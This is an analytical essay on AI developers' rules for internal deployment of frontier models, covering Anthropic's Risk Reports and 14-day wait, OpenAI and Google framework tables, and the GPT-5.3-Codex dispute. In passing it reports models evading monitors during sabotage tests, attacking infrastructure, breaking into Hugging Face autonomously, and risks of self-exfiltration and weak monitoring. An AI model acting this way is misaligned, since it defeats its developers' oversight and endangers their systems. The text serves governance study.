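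This trigger resembles the one Maheshwari and colleagues proposed for reports to regulators, since both compare an internal model with earlier ones. But under Anthropic's policy, weapons risk does not bring an internal model into scope, so a version that was unusually helpful with biological weapons could be left out if it added little risk of misalignment or automated research.

For each model in scope, Anthropic must present its test results, its safeguards and their effectiveness, and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. If it started using such a model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Anthropic must also either keep to the safeguards it has described or report noteworthy changes. It could therefore drop a safeguard and usually not disclose this until the next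 report.

Anthropic has to publish an early analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more of these risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start at that determination, not at first internal use. Employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from about February 24, 2026. If this rule had applied and Anthropic had made the determination that day, the analysis would have been due on March 26, twelve days before the public announcement. If Anthropic had taken two weeks to decide, the analysis would have been due after the announcement.

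Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models as of July 15, when the company's most capable model was an internal one called Model 2, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through internal use. It also describes how it reviews models before internal deployment, how it monitors their work afterwards, and which actions it blocks.

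The report also disclosed failures. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had previously missed. The gap led Anthropic to revise an earlier risk rating. A capability level would not have revealed either problem, since neither depended on a model becoming more capable.

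### Approval and outside review

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and approve the plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. None of these steps has to happen before employees start using a new model. At least 200 employees receive the report without redactions and can raise concerns.

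Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and have other incentives to be candid. They see almost the whole text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may publish anything except confidential information.

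A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

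Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." In July, the company decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that, according to a document from the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably does not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. But mandatory outside review depends on a particular model crossing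 the threshold, so it is unclear whether the filing means the next Risk Report must be reviewed.

### METR's reviews

METR reviewed parts of the August report before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its first report.

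Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

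This reassurance is fragile. If the risk is low mainly because the models lack certain abilities, it may rise with the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same. Reporting every three to six months is quite slow for that kind of change, so a lot depends on Anthropic recognising when an early analysis is due.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not independently examine the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

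METR had much better access when it studied automated research, but it could publish less of what it found. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that decides whether outside review is mandatory.

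### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has also adopted an internal-use rule that requires no judgement about a model's capability level. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment.

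A new model triggers the wait whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. This avoids relying on the kind of ambiguous test results that led Anthropic to abandon its levels, and it removes the incentive to delay an unwelcome finding. It also restricts one of the most consequential internal uses when the company knows least about the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the wait would have covered the first two of the six weeks before the announcement.

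The two-week wait is short, though, and its length doesn't depend on how much better the model is than its predecessor. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and an alignment review, but not for a long laboratory study. Employees could presumably still use the model for other work during the wait, including work on sensitive systems. Someone also has to decide which models count as new and frontier. Repeated updates could make an existing model much more capable without clearly starting another wait.

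The rule is not in version 3.4, so Anthropic can end the experiment without changing its policy. Amodei wants legislation to go further and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That proposal would again require a judgement about capability, since somebody would have to decide what "much stronger" means.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures can keep pace with development, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This makes its rules for internal models more important. The next Risk Report automatically covers any publicly deployed model, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model adds significant risk.

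### Flexibility and fixed duties

The table compares what the two versions of the policy required for an internal model that might be misaligned.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Reaching AI R&D-4, or Anthropic's failure to rule it out | Anthropic's finding that the model adds significant risk |
| What Anthropic has to write | A case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | An analysis of the risk, whatever its conclusion |
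| If the safeguards are inadequate | Interim measures, withdrawal or a pause in training | No fixed consequence in most cases |
| Does the policy fix future safeguards in advance? | Partly, since ASL-4 was largely undefined | No, apart from maintaining existing protections |

GovAI was critical of the new policy at first but became more positive. Its researchers regret that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because this makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they doubt that Anthropic would have paused, and think it better to be honest about this than to retain a commitment it would not honor. They particularly welcome the coverage of internal models, which no other frontier company had reported on in such a structured way. Their main reservation about the reports is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to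 redact.

Anthropic's record since February partly supports this favourable view. Anthropic never produced an affirmative case under the old levels, whereas its August report covered its strongest internal model, along with permissions, monitoring and past mistakes. Anthropic can also change its analysis when a new danger appears, without first defining a new level.

The drawback is that a bad result has few automatic consequences. Anthropic could report that a model's risk was high, explain why it thought the benefits were worth it, and continue. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it has promised to delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety. It has also promised to delay if every close rival has strong safeguards and it does not yet match them. Neither promise applies in the more likely case that several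 companies are close together and some have weak safeguards.

Reports are also harder to enforce than fixed duties. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove. An auditor can more easily check whether Anthropic waited 14 days or published an analysis on time than whether a risk is "low".

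Reporting on internal models or briefly restricting their use therefore does not seem to require safety levels, but requirements that become stricter as models become more dangerous do need some way of ranking the danger. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic could also bring back the affirmative case it dropped and add it to the 14-day wait, so that a new model could begin capabilities research only after the board had accepted a written case.

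## How internal-use rules fit paired security and deployment tables

Anthropic's old levels paired a Security Standard with a Deployment Standard, and OpenAI and Google still separate protecting a model's weights from controlling its use. Any new duty for internal use has to fit into that division. Google puts only its recommended security levels in tables and describes deployment safeguards in prose, while OpenAI lists all the safeguards for a threshold in a single cell. The table below sorts both texts into the same three columns.

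| Capability level | Security | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Filled: controls at the High standard | Filled: safeguards against misuse | Partly filled: safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale use |
| OpenAI, High in self-improvement | Filled: controls at the High standard | Empty | Empty |
| Google, cyber CCL | Filled: level 2+ recommended | Filled: safeguards and a safety case | Expressly exempt |
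| Google, CCL for accelerating AI research | Filled: level 3 recommended | Filled: safeguards and a safety case | Partly filled: the same, for high-risk use |
| Google, CCL for automating AI research | Filled: level 4 recommended | Filled: safeguards and a safety case | Partly filled: the same, for high-risk use |

All five security cells and four of the five external deployment cells have an entry. None of the internal cells is completely filled.

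OpenAI's table leaves a cell empty for models that reach High in self-improvement, without exempting them from safeguards. OpenAI calls the table's entries "guidelines", and its general rule is that any covered system at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. Its Safety Advisory Group could therefore ask for more than the table lists. Google, by contrast, states that internal deployment needs no deployment safeguards for its cyber CCL. Google would have to reverse that published judgement to add them, while OpenAI could fill in its empty cell without contradicting anything it has written.

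OpenAI's High cyber entry has another gap, which appears when misuse by a person is separated from harm by the model itself.

| Source of harm | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A person misuses the model | Safeguards required | Empty |
| The model acts on its own | Empty | Safeguards required at large scale |

OpenAI seems to have matched each danger with the setting where it expected that danger to be greatest. But a customer's agent can also misbehave. When preparing Astra for release, OpenAI treated unauthorised actions by the model as a risk in "both internal development and external deployment". Astra was at Critical, where the requirements are stricter, but the same reasoning applies to a model at High. A company that adds an internal column should therefore list misuse and misalignment separately in both deployment columns. Otherwise it could enter only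 "staff vetting" under internal deployment, which addresses misuse but not misalignment.

### Why the security column already covers internal use

OpenAI requires safeguards before a High model is deployed, but it requires "appropriate security controls" for such models "as they are developed". Google must meet two conditions before "further development or deployment" of a model at a CCL, one on deployment safeguards and one on security. It gets a similar result to OpenAI's by limiting only the deployment condition to certain uses. Its definition of security measures also includes hardening access to the parameters of unreleased models.

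In a footnote, Google explains that deployment safeguards have to differ by type of risk, because the type of risk determines which deployments could cause severe harm. It says that protecting the weights from theft or alteration is useful against both misuse and AI research risks, whoever is using the model.

Some security controls also govern how employees work. At High, OpenAI limits employees' access to what their jobs require, makes them use multi-factor authentication and managed devices, and requires several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Google's examples for level 2+ include checking training data for tampering and processing untrusted inputs in a sandbox. A company adding a column for internal-use rules would already have several of the entries among its security controls.

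Most of these controls concern who can reach the weights or alter the company's systems. They do much less about what happens after an authorised employee starts an agent. For example, an engineer might log in properly from a managed laptop and give an agent permission to edit code. The agent could then copy confidential files to a place where they do not belong, even though the weights remain secure.

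Some safeguards could go in either the security or the deployment table. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists sandboxing and limits on internet access and credentials as safeguards against a misaligned model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* listed isolated testing environments, restricted network access and sandboxed execution as security controls. For a model at High in cybersecurity, sandboxing is required only for large-scale internal deployment if it counts as a misalignment safeguard. Counting it as a security control makes it mandatory during development, before anyone has to decide what "large-scale" means.

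OpenAI used the security label this broadly for Astra when it paused internal activities of any scale with the model that did not yet meet the strengthened security requirements. A company could therefore extend its control over internal use quite far by labeling more requirements as security. This would be effective but a little misleading, because readers of the security column would expect rules about theft.

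### What Google's exemption covers

Google's "current assessment" is that it can rely on background checks and access restrictions to prevent misuse by staff. It says that further measures are unnecessary "at this stage", but it continues to watch for risks from insiders. The exemption is therefore a provisional finding about Google's workforce, and a serious case of insider misuse would be a good reason to revisit it.

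The finding is more plausible when a small group has access than when most of the company does, because access restrictions offer less protection as more people gain access. However, the exemption covers internal deployments of any size.

The security and deployment columns also depend on each other here. Google counts background checks among the ordinary controls that justify the exemption, but also lists checks on people with sensitive access among the additional measures that may raise security from level 2 to level 2+. If Google accepted security below its recommendation and vetted fewer people, it would also weaken its reason for leaving the internal cell exempt. The framework doesn't require Google to reconsider the exemption when its security changes.

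### RAND levels and a model that steals itself

RAND defined its levels by the kind of attacker a company wants to keep out. For the AI research CCLs, Google says security also protects against a model "exfiltrating itself" by copying its own weights out of the company's control. In a footnote, Google concedes that RAND's framework "is not specifically designed to address this case" and says it uses the framework because nothing more useful is available.

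Security levels designed to stop thieves fit self-exfiltration poorly. A thief normally starts outside and has to get in, while the model is already running on the company's machines. Its actions may look like ordinary work, and it may already have some of the permissions it would need to copy itself out because its job requires them. Background checks are useless against a model, but measures such as limits on outgoing data, isolation of the weights and rules that stop anyone from gaining access alone work against both thieves and models. Level 3 or 4 would therefore provide some protection against self-exfiltration, but the level number does not show how much.

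The problem may be worse at the cyber CCL, for which Google does not mention self-exfiltration. Google recommends level 2+ partly because automated defence could limit the damage after a theft. That reason concerns what a thief could do with the model, and is little help in judging whether the model could defeat level 2+ from inside. During OpenAI's tests, Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. A company with such a model would want to base its security level partly on what the model itself could break.

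Google recommends only level 3 security for a model that accelerates AI research because it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into its workflows. The weights alone would therefore be worth less to a thief. If that is right, the most powerful version of the system exists only inside Google, where the model has all its tools and connections. This supports lighter security for the weights but makes safeguards on internal use more important.

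### When the two designs are equivalent

Neither company writes its rules as formulas, but formulas make it easier to see when a separate tier can do something an extended level cannot.

A model with capabilities x has reached level L(x), which determines its security duties, S(L), and deployment duties, D(L). The variable u describes an internal use, including the model's tools and permissions, the number of copies, their purpose and the amount of human review.

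An extended level adds internal duties I(L, u), which can vary with the use but otherwise depend only on the model's level. A separate tier has duties T(x, u), which can depend on any of the model's capabilities.

The extended level can reproduce the separate tier exactly when the following condition holds:

For any models x and y, if L(x) = L(y), then T(x, u) = T(y, u) for every use u.

Extended safety levels can give the same results as a separate internal-use tier only if models at the same level always need the same internal duties for the same use. An extended level has only one entry for each use, so if two models at that level need different duties, the entry must be wrong for at least one of them. If this never happens, the company can get identical results by copying the tier's duties into the entry for each level and use.

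A separate tier can copy any extended level by basing its rules only on a model's level. Separate tiers are therefore at least as flexible as extended levels, though a company may not need any extra flexibility.

Some rules that look like separate tiers easily meet the condition. Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's review before work outside isolation do not depend on a capability level, so a company could write either rule into a set of levels by repeating it at every one. It would also need an entry for models that have reached no level and another for models that nobody has assessed yet. Google currently has no such entry for models below all its levels, because it considers them acceptable for deployment without further conditions.

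When a framework covers several kinds of danger, L(x) is a list of levels, one for each kind. OpenAI tracks three categories, and a model might be High in cybersecurity and self-improvement but below High in biology. OpenAI's table gives the duties for each category separately, and the company adds them together.

Adding duties in this way doesn't work for a duty that applies only to a combination of rows. Suppose a company wanted to require board approval before a model that was High in both cybersecurity and self-improvement could work on training systems. If the company put this duty in the cybersecurity row, it would also cover models that were High only in cybersecurity. If it put the duty in the self-improvement row, it would also cover models that were High only in self-improvement. The company would need a rule that refers to both rows.

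### Two models at High

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Two models could both do this even if Model A can work alone for days and Model B loses track of its task after about an hour and needs a person to correct it.

The company wants to run each model as 1,000 coding agents with access to its source code and build servers, and employees will review only the finished work. A separate tier might require a monitor for model A that follows its whole sequence of actions and can halt it, but only logs and ordinary code review for model B. The condition fails because the requirements differ for two models with the same level and the same use.

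An extended level has to treat models A and B alike. If it requires the full monitor for both, the company pays for protection that model B may not need. At OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20%, a company spending $10 million a month to run model B would spend about $2 million more. If the level requires only logs and code review, model A could do a lot of damage before anyone looked at its work.

OpenAI is concerned about cyber skill combined with long-range autonomy, but the requirement in its table depends only on the cyber level and the scale of internal use.

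OpenAI's framework can still treat the models differently. It sets out five possible claims about a misaligned model, one of which is that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks alone. The evidence for this claim is a set of long-range autonomy tests, and OpenAI lists the corresponding safeguards as "not applicable". Model B could meet the requirement by failing those tests, while model A would need evidence about its alignment, oversight or restrictions.

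Whether the designs are equivalent therefore depends partly on how a company words its duties. If the company must show that the risk is sufficiently low, it can have the same duty for both models and meet it differently for each. But if it must run a particular monitor, the extended level is too coarse, because it requires that monitor for both models. Wording duties as goals makes the levels more flexible, but it leaves more to the people who judge whether the evidence is good enough.

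Model B's weakness may also be easier to overcome than the tests suggest. An engineer could write a program that restarts it every hour with notes from the previous session, and model B might then work for days. The limit on its autonomy therefore depends partly on how the company uses it. The company could account for this in the description of use by requiring full monitoring for any High cyber model that runs for more than, say, four hours, including through linked sessions. This would largely repair the extended level, since model A would be monitored on long jobs and model B would rarely need monitoring.

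This repair fails when models differ within a single short session. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to. The cyber threshold measures how well a model can attack computer systems, so two models at the same level could differ in how easy they are to monitor. Reading the model's reasoning might be adequate for one and weak for the other, even with the same tools, permissions and time limit.

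A capability level also leaves out how a model tends to behave. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard cyber task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is at the High level, tried to in 56% of the tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra, which is at Critical, never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

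The model with the more dangerous abilities thus behaved better. OpenAI still had good reason to apply stricter rules to Astra, because a rare failure by a stronger attacker can do more harm, and Astra's skill at evading monitors makes its good behaviour harder to confirm. But if two models at the *same* level had such different records, a sensible tier would probably give them different permissions, so its formula would have to include the models' tendencies as well as their capabilities.

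### A real departure from the condition

The monitoring rule that OpenAI described in August 2026 seems to have broken the condition in practice, because it applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol rather than to all models at High.

That line appears to fall within the High level. OpenAI deployed its first High cyber model in February and also rated the later GPT-5.6 Sol as High. If the February model was less capable, as seems likely, it fell outside the rule. Monitoring could then be mandatory for only one of two High models, even if both underwent the same evaluation with the same tools. OpenAI's existing levels could not reproduce that rule without a new threshold.

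By November, the difference had largely disappeared. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its frontier models with tools. Apart from which models count as frontier, this newer rule depends on the use, so a company could easily add it to every level. Extending the monitoring to more models made the rule simpler, but it also took more computing power.

### A third column

The smallest change is to add an internal-use column beside the columns for security and external deployment, which puts the formula I(L, u) in table form. Google could replace the exemption for its cyber CCL with a requirement to monitor any model that has network access or staff credentials. OpenAI could fill the blank for High self-improvement with a requirement to present evidence about misalignment before the model works on its successor.

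A company could add an internal-use column and leave the existing security and external deployment cells as they are. It would have to fill in every internal cell, even if only with "no additional duty", which would make omissions easier to notice. It should also add a row for models that have no level or are awaiting assessment, since the column would otherwise start too late to cover some internal uses.

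The column can account for permissions and running time because these are part of u, but it cannot distinguish two High models with different monitorability. To cover both models, the company would have to word the duty as a goal or apply the stricter requirement to each.

### A new row

A company can instead make L(x) more precise by adding a capability level for whatever the existing levels miss. If OpenAI created a threshold for long-range autonomy, models A and B would no longer have the same list of levels, and the company could set different requirements for each.

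To move long-range autonomy from a Research Category to a tracked one, OpenAI would have to find the risk plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, it thought the threat model was not yet mature enough. Its experience with long-running models has since provided some of the missing evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI concluded that persistence gave these models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

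A row for autonomy would still need to refer to other rows, because a model that can work alone for weeks poses little threat if it is translating but is dangerous if it can hack skillfully. OpenAI's proposed misalignment report for autonomous models already depends on the models' levels in the tracked categories.

Adding rows takes a lot of work because each needs a threat model, a threshold and reliable tests. It also multiplies the combinations to consider. If a company divided High cyber models by whether they could work alone, whether their reasoning was readable and whether they could evade basic oversight, it would have eight possible types. Most would probably need similar duties, but someone would have to check. A row for a new ability would also not change the duties for an unchanged model when an employee gave it administrator permissions.

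A company that adds a row for internal deployment would also have to fill in the table's other columns. It may leave the security column blank, because it is not obvious which security level suits a model that works alone for a long time but has no other dangerous ability. Google faced this problem with its stealth TCL and recommended no particular level, asking only for "adequate" security.

### A separate table

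A separate table could have a row for each internal use, such as evaluation in isolation, coding with staff credentials, or work on security infrastructure. Each row would have its own rules on access, monitoring and approval, and those rules could become stricter for more capable models. This table is the formula T(x, u), and it can set different rules for models A and B without changing their levels.

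OpenAI has parts of such a table in practice. In August, it required its strictest security for work involving Astra or other cyber models, and for all other cyber-related workloads. The type of work could therefore trigger this requirement even if the model was fairly ordinary. OpenAI also required stronger isolation for any frontier research workload that ran model-written code.

OpenAI's November scheme goes further by using different categories of safeguard. 日本時事新聞 describes four layers: alignment, security and isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring and response. OpenAI combines them differently at each stage. A table built on these layers would not have to classify a sandbox as either a security measure or a deployment measure.

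The company would not need to rewrite its existing security and external deployment tables, but it would need a rule for overlaps. A model at High might need one kind of isolation for security and another for internal use. The natural rule is to apply the stricter duty, which works when one duty includes the other, as with two time limits, but may not work when the duties conflict. For example, encrypted storage that few people can open protects the weights but could slow investigators who need to examine a model after an incident.

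| Repair | Can it treat models A and B differently? | Can it respond to new permissions? | Effect on existing tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third column | Only through their use or a duty worded as a goal | Yes | One more cell for each level, plus entries for unrated models |
| New row | Yes | No | A new threshold, new tests and an entry in every column |
| Separate table | Yes | Yes | None, apart from a rule for overlaps |

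A third column would suit Google quite well, since its rules already distinguish high-risk internal use from other internal use. The column would also be useful for OpenAI, but it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's current practice, which depends on the kind of workload as well as the model. OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In that rewrite, it could add misalignment duties to each level, keep a short separate table for workloads, and add a new row only for an ability that it can test reliably.

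## Which design makes the duties clearer

A rule on internal use is clear if people can tell from the published text which duty applies to a model, when it starts, and who decides. Employees need this information to follow the rule, and outsiders need it to judge whether the company complied. A clear rule can still be weak. Google's exemption for employees' use of models at its cyber level is easy to understand, whether or not it is justified.

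The first time OpenAI's rule on internal use at High cyber capability mattered, it led to a dispute over how to read one row of the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of not following the rule, and OpenAI replied that the rule did not apply.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The model was the first to pass OpenAI's preset scores on all three of its cyber tests, and it completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that passing these tests does not prove a model is at High. The company applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule High out.

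At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed the model without these safeguards, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since January, so a violation could have cost OpenAI millions of dollars.

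OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it has long-range autonomy as well as High cyber capability, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company had already given this interpretation in a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous and could seem to require the safeguards regardless of a model's autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was using the supposed ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan.

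The disagreement had practical consequences because OpenAI conceded that its existing monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. OpenAI had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, and the system covered all internal use of Codex through standard software, but it did not run in real time and so could not stop a harmful action as it happened. If the duty applied, the company needed either stronger oversight or another argument that the model was safe.

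### What the framework's wording supports

The framework's table has one column for the risk at each capability level and another for the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains its concern about models that can both hack and work alone for long periods. In the safeguards column, OpenAI lists the misalignment duty without mentioning autonomy.

The Midas Project's interpretation follows this layout: reaching the threshold triggers the duty, and the risk column explains why the duty exists. The framework's section on choosing safeguards supports this reading because it matches safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI's interpretation relies more on the rule's purpose. The column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", so a company might reasonably think it can omit them when a model lacks an ability that the risk depends on.

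Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. Its "potential response" to long-range autonomy is a misalignment report for any autonomous model at High or Critical, which would already cover a model with both abilities. If the duty in the cyber row also depended on autonomy, it would add little except a firmer requirement. A reader would normally expect the cyber row to cover something more.

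Zach Stein-Perlman noticed the problem ten months before the dispute. He listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability in his April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, but added "probably". He explained in a footnote that the text was unclear and that the duty might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. He also noted that OpenAI promised to publish test results for its main categories but not for its Research Categories, which include long-range autonomy. If the duty did depend on autonomy, outsiders might never see the test result that determined whether it applied.

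His commentary is useful evidence because he wrote it before any model had reached the threshold. It suggests that Calvin was wrong to see no ambiguity in the wording, although the Midas Project still has the better argument about what the text requires. It also means that OpenAI could have corrected the wording long before it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How OpenAI judged autonomy

Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, someone still has to decide whether a model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that it had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But it said it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The Midas Project argued that these proxies could not settle the question, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model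 had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The other evidence in the system card was mixed. Irregular, an AI security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it find new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI thought the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

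OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but it did not assume long-range autonomy, even though it had no good test for it. The framework does not explain why uncertainty should trigger one condition and not the other.

The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex can automate a complete cyber operation, and the framework's example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. A person might still direct an automated operation, but a company that cannot rule out this kind of automation will find it hard to rule out long-range autonomy.

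OpenAI could have accepted that the duty applied and used the same evidence to argue, in a Safeguards Report, that the model could not carry out harmful tasks on its own. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to judge whether the argument was good enough.

That argument might have been hard to make. Apollo Research tested the model's ability to sabotage AI research and gave it an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage, so the tests did not show that the model could work alone for long or would choose to cause harm.

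### No public resolution

California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the complaint. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports no enforcement action before the dispute resurfaced in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

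That seems to meet OpenAI's extra condition, but an evaluation is not a large-scale internal deployment in any natural sense. The duty would apply more clearly to ordinary staff use of GPT-5.6 Sol, once that use is large enough.

The critics also thought the models might have reached the Critical threshold. Johnston said a plain reading suggested they had, but he acknowledged that the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and that it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face were severe enough. A model might have to take control of the core of an operating system to qualify. A separate internal tier that used the same threshold would have the same ambiguity.

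OpenAI has been slow to publish the promised clarification. When it confirmed Astra's Critical rating in September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. Its practice has changed faster. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that the company monitors all internal tool use. This gives employees a much clearer rule than they had in February, but OpenAI announced it in a separate publication, and the row in the framework is as ambiguous as before.

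### Would a separate tier have helped?

The dispute suggests an argument for a separate tier, though neither side made it. Companies overlook internal duties when they put them in a table row written mainly for release. A separate tier would make those duties visible and therefore easier to check.

There is some evidence that OpenAI neglected the part of the row on internal deployment. According to the system card, its cyber preparations had "focused primarily on misuse risks". Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a filter meant to stop users from getting dangerous help. For internal deployment, OpenAI had monitoring that it considered inadequate for a Safeguards Report, and it had no robust test of the ability that, by its own account, the duty depended on. A separate tier with its own approval step might have made somebody responsible for finishing this work.

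But the words were not hidden, since Stein-Perlman found them in the month OpenAI published them and OpenAI discussed them in the system card. The two sides disagreed about a condition attached to the duty, and they could have had the same argument if OpenAI had moved the sentences to a page headed "Internal use".

A separate tier would make internal duties easier to find, but the company would have to keep a second set of levels consistent with the first. OpenAI already has this problem because it wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. The second cyber tier in that document, the Frontier Governance Framework, repeats the definition of High almost word for word. However, it comes with only a general promise of appropriate safeguards, while High comes with a specific misalignment duty for internal use.

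The legal status of the two documents adds to the confusion. OpenAI now designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's SB 53, but the disputed duty remains in the Preparedness Framework. A future complaint about that duty might therefore be harder to bring under the law, although a court could disagree because OpenAI describes the two documents as jointly setting out its practices.

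A separate tier also needs a precisely worded scope. If it began at "significant internal use", employees would have to guess what that meant, just as they do with "large-scale". The monitoring rule that OpenAI announced in August is more precise, though it doesn't create a separate tier. It specifies which activities and models need monitoring, which teams respond to an alert and how long they have to respond.

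A visible duty is easier to check only if the people checking it also have the facts. The system card's section on internal deployment does not state when employees' use of GPT-5.3-Codex became large-scale, or whether it did, so an outsider could know exactly what the rule required and still be unable to tell whether OpenAI had broken it. Outside assessors could help. In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire independently evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements include a secure workspace at the company, discussions with employees and a procedure for disputes. Such assessors could find out when internal use began and how many people had access, but they would still need a definite rule to compare with what they found.

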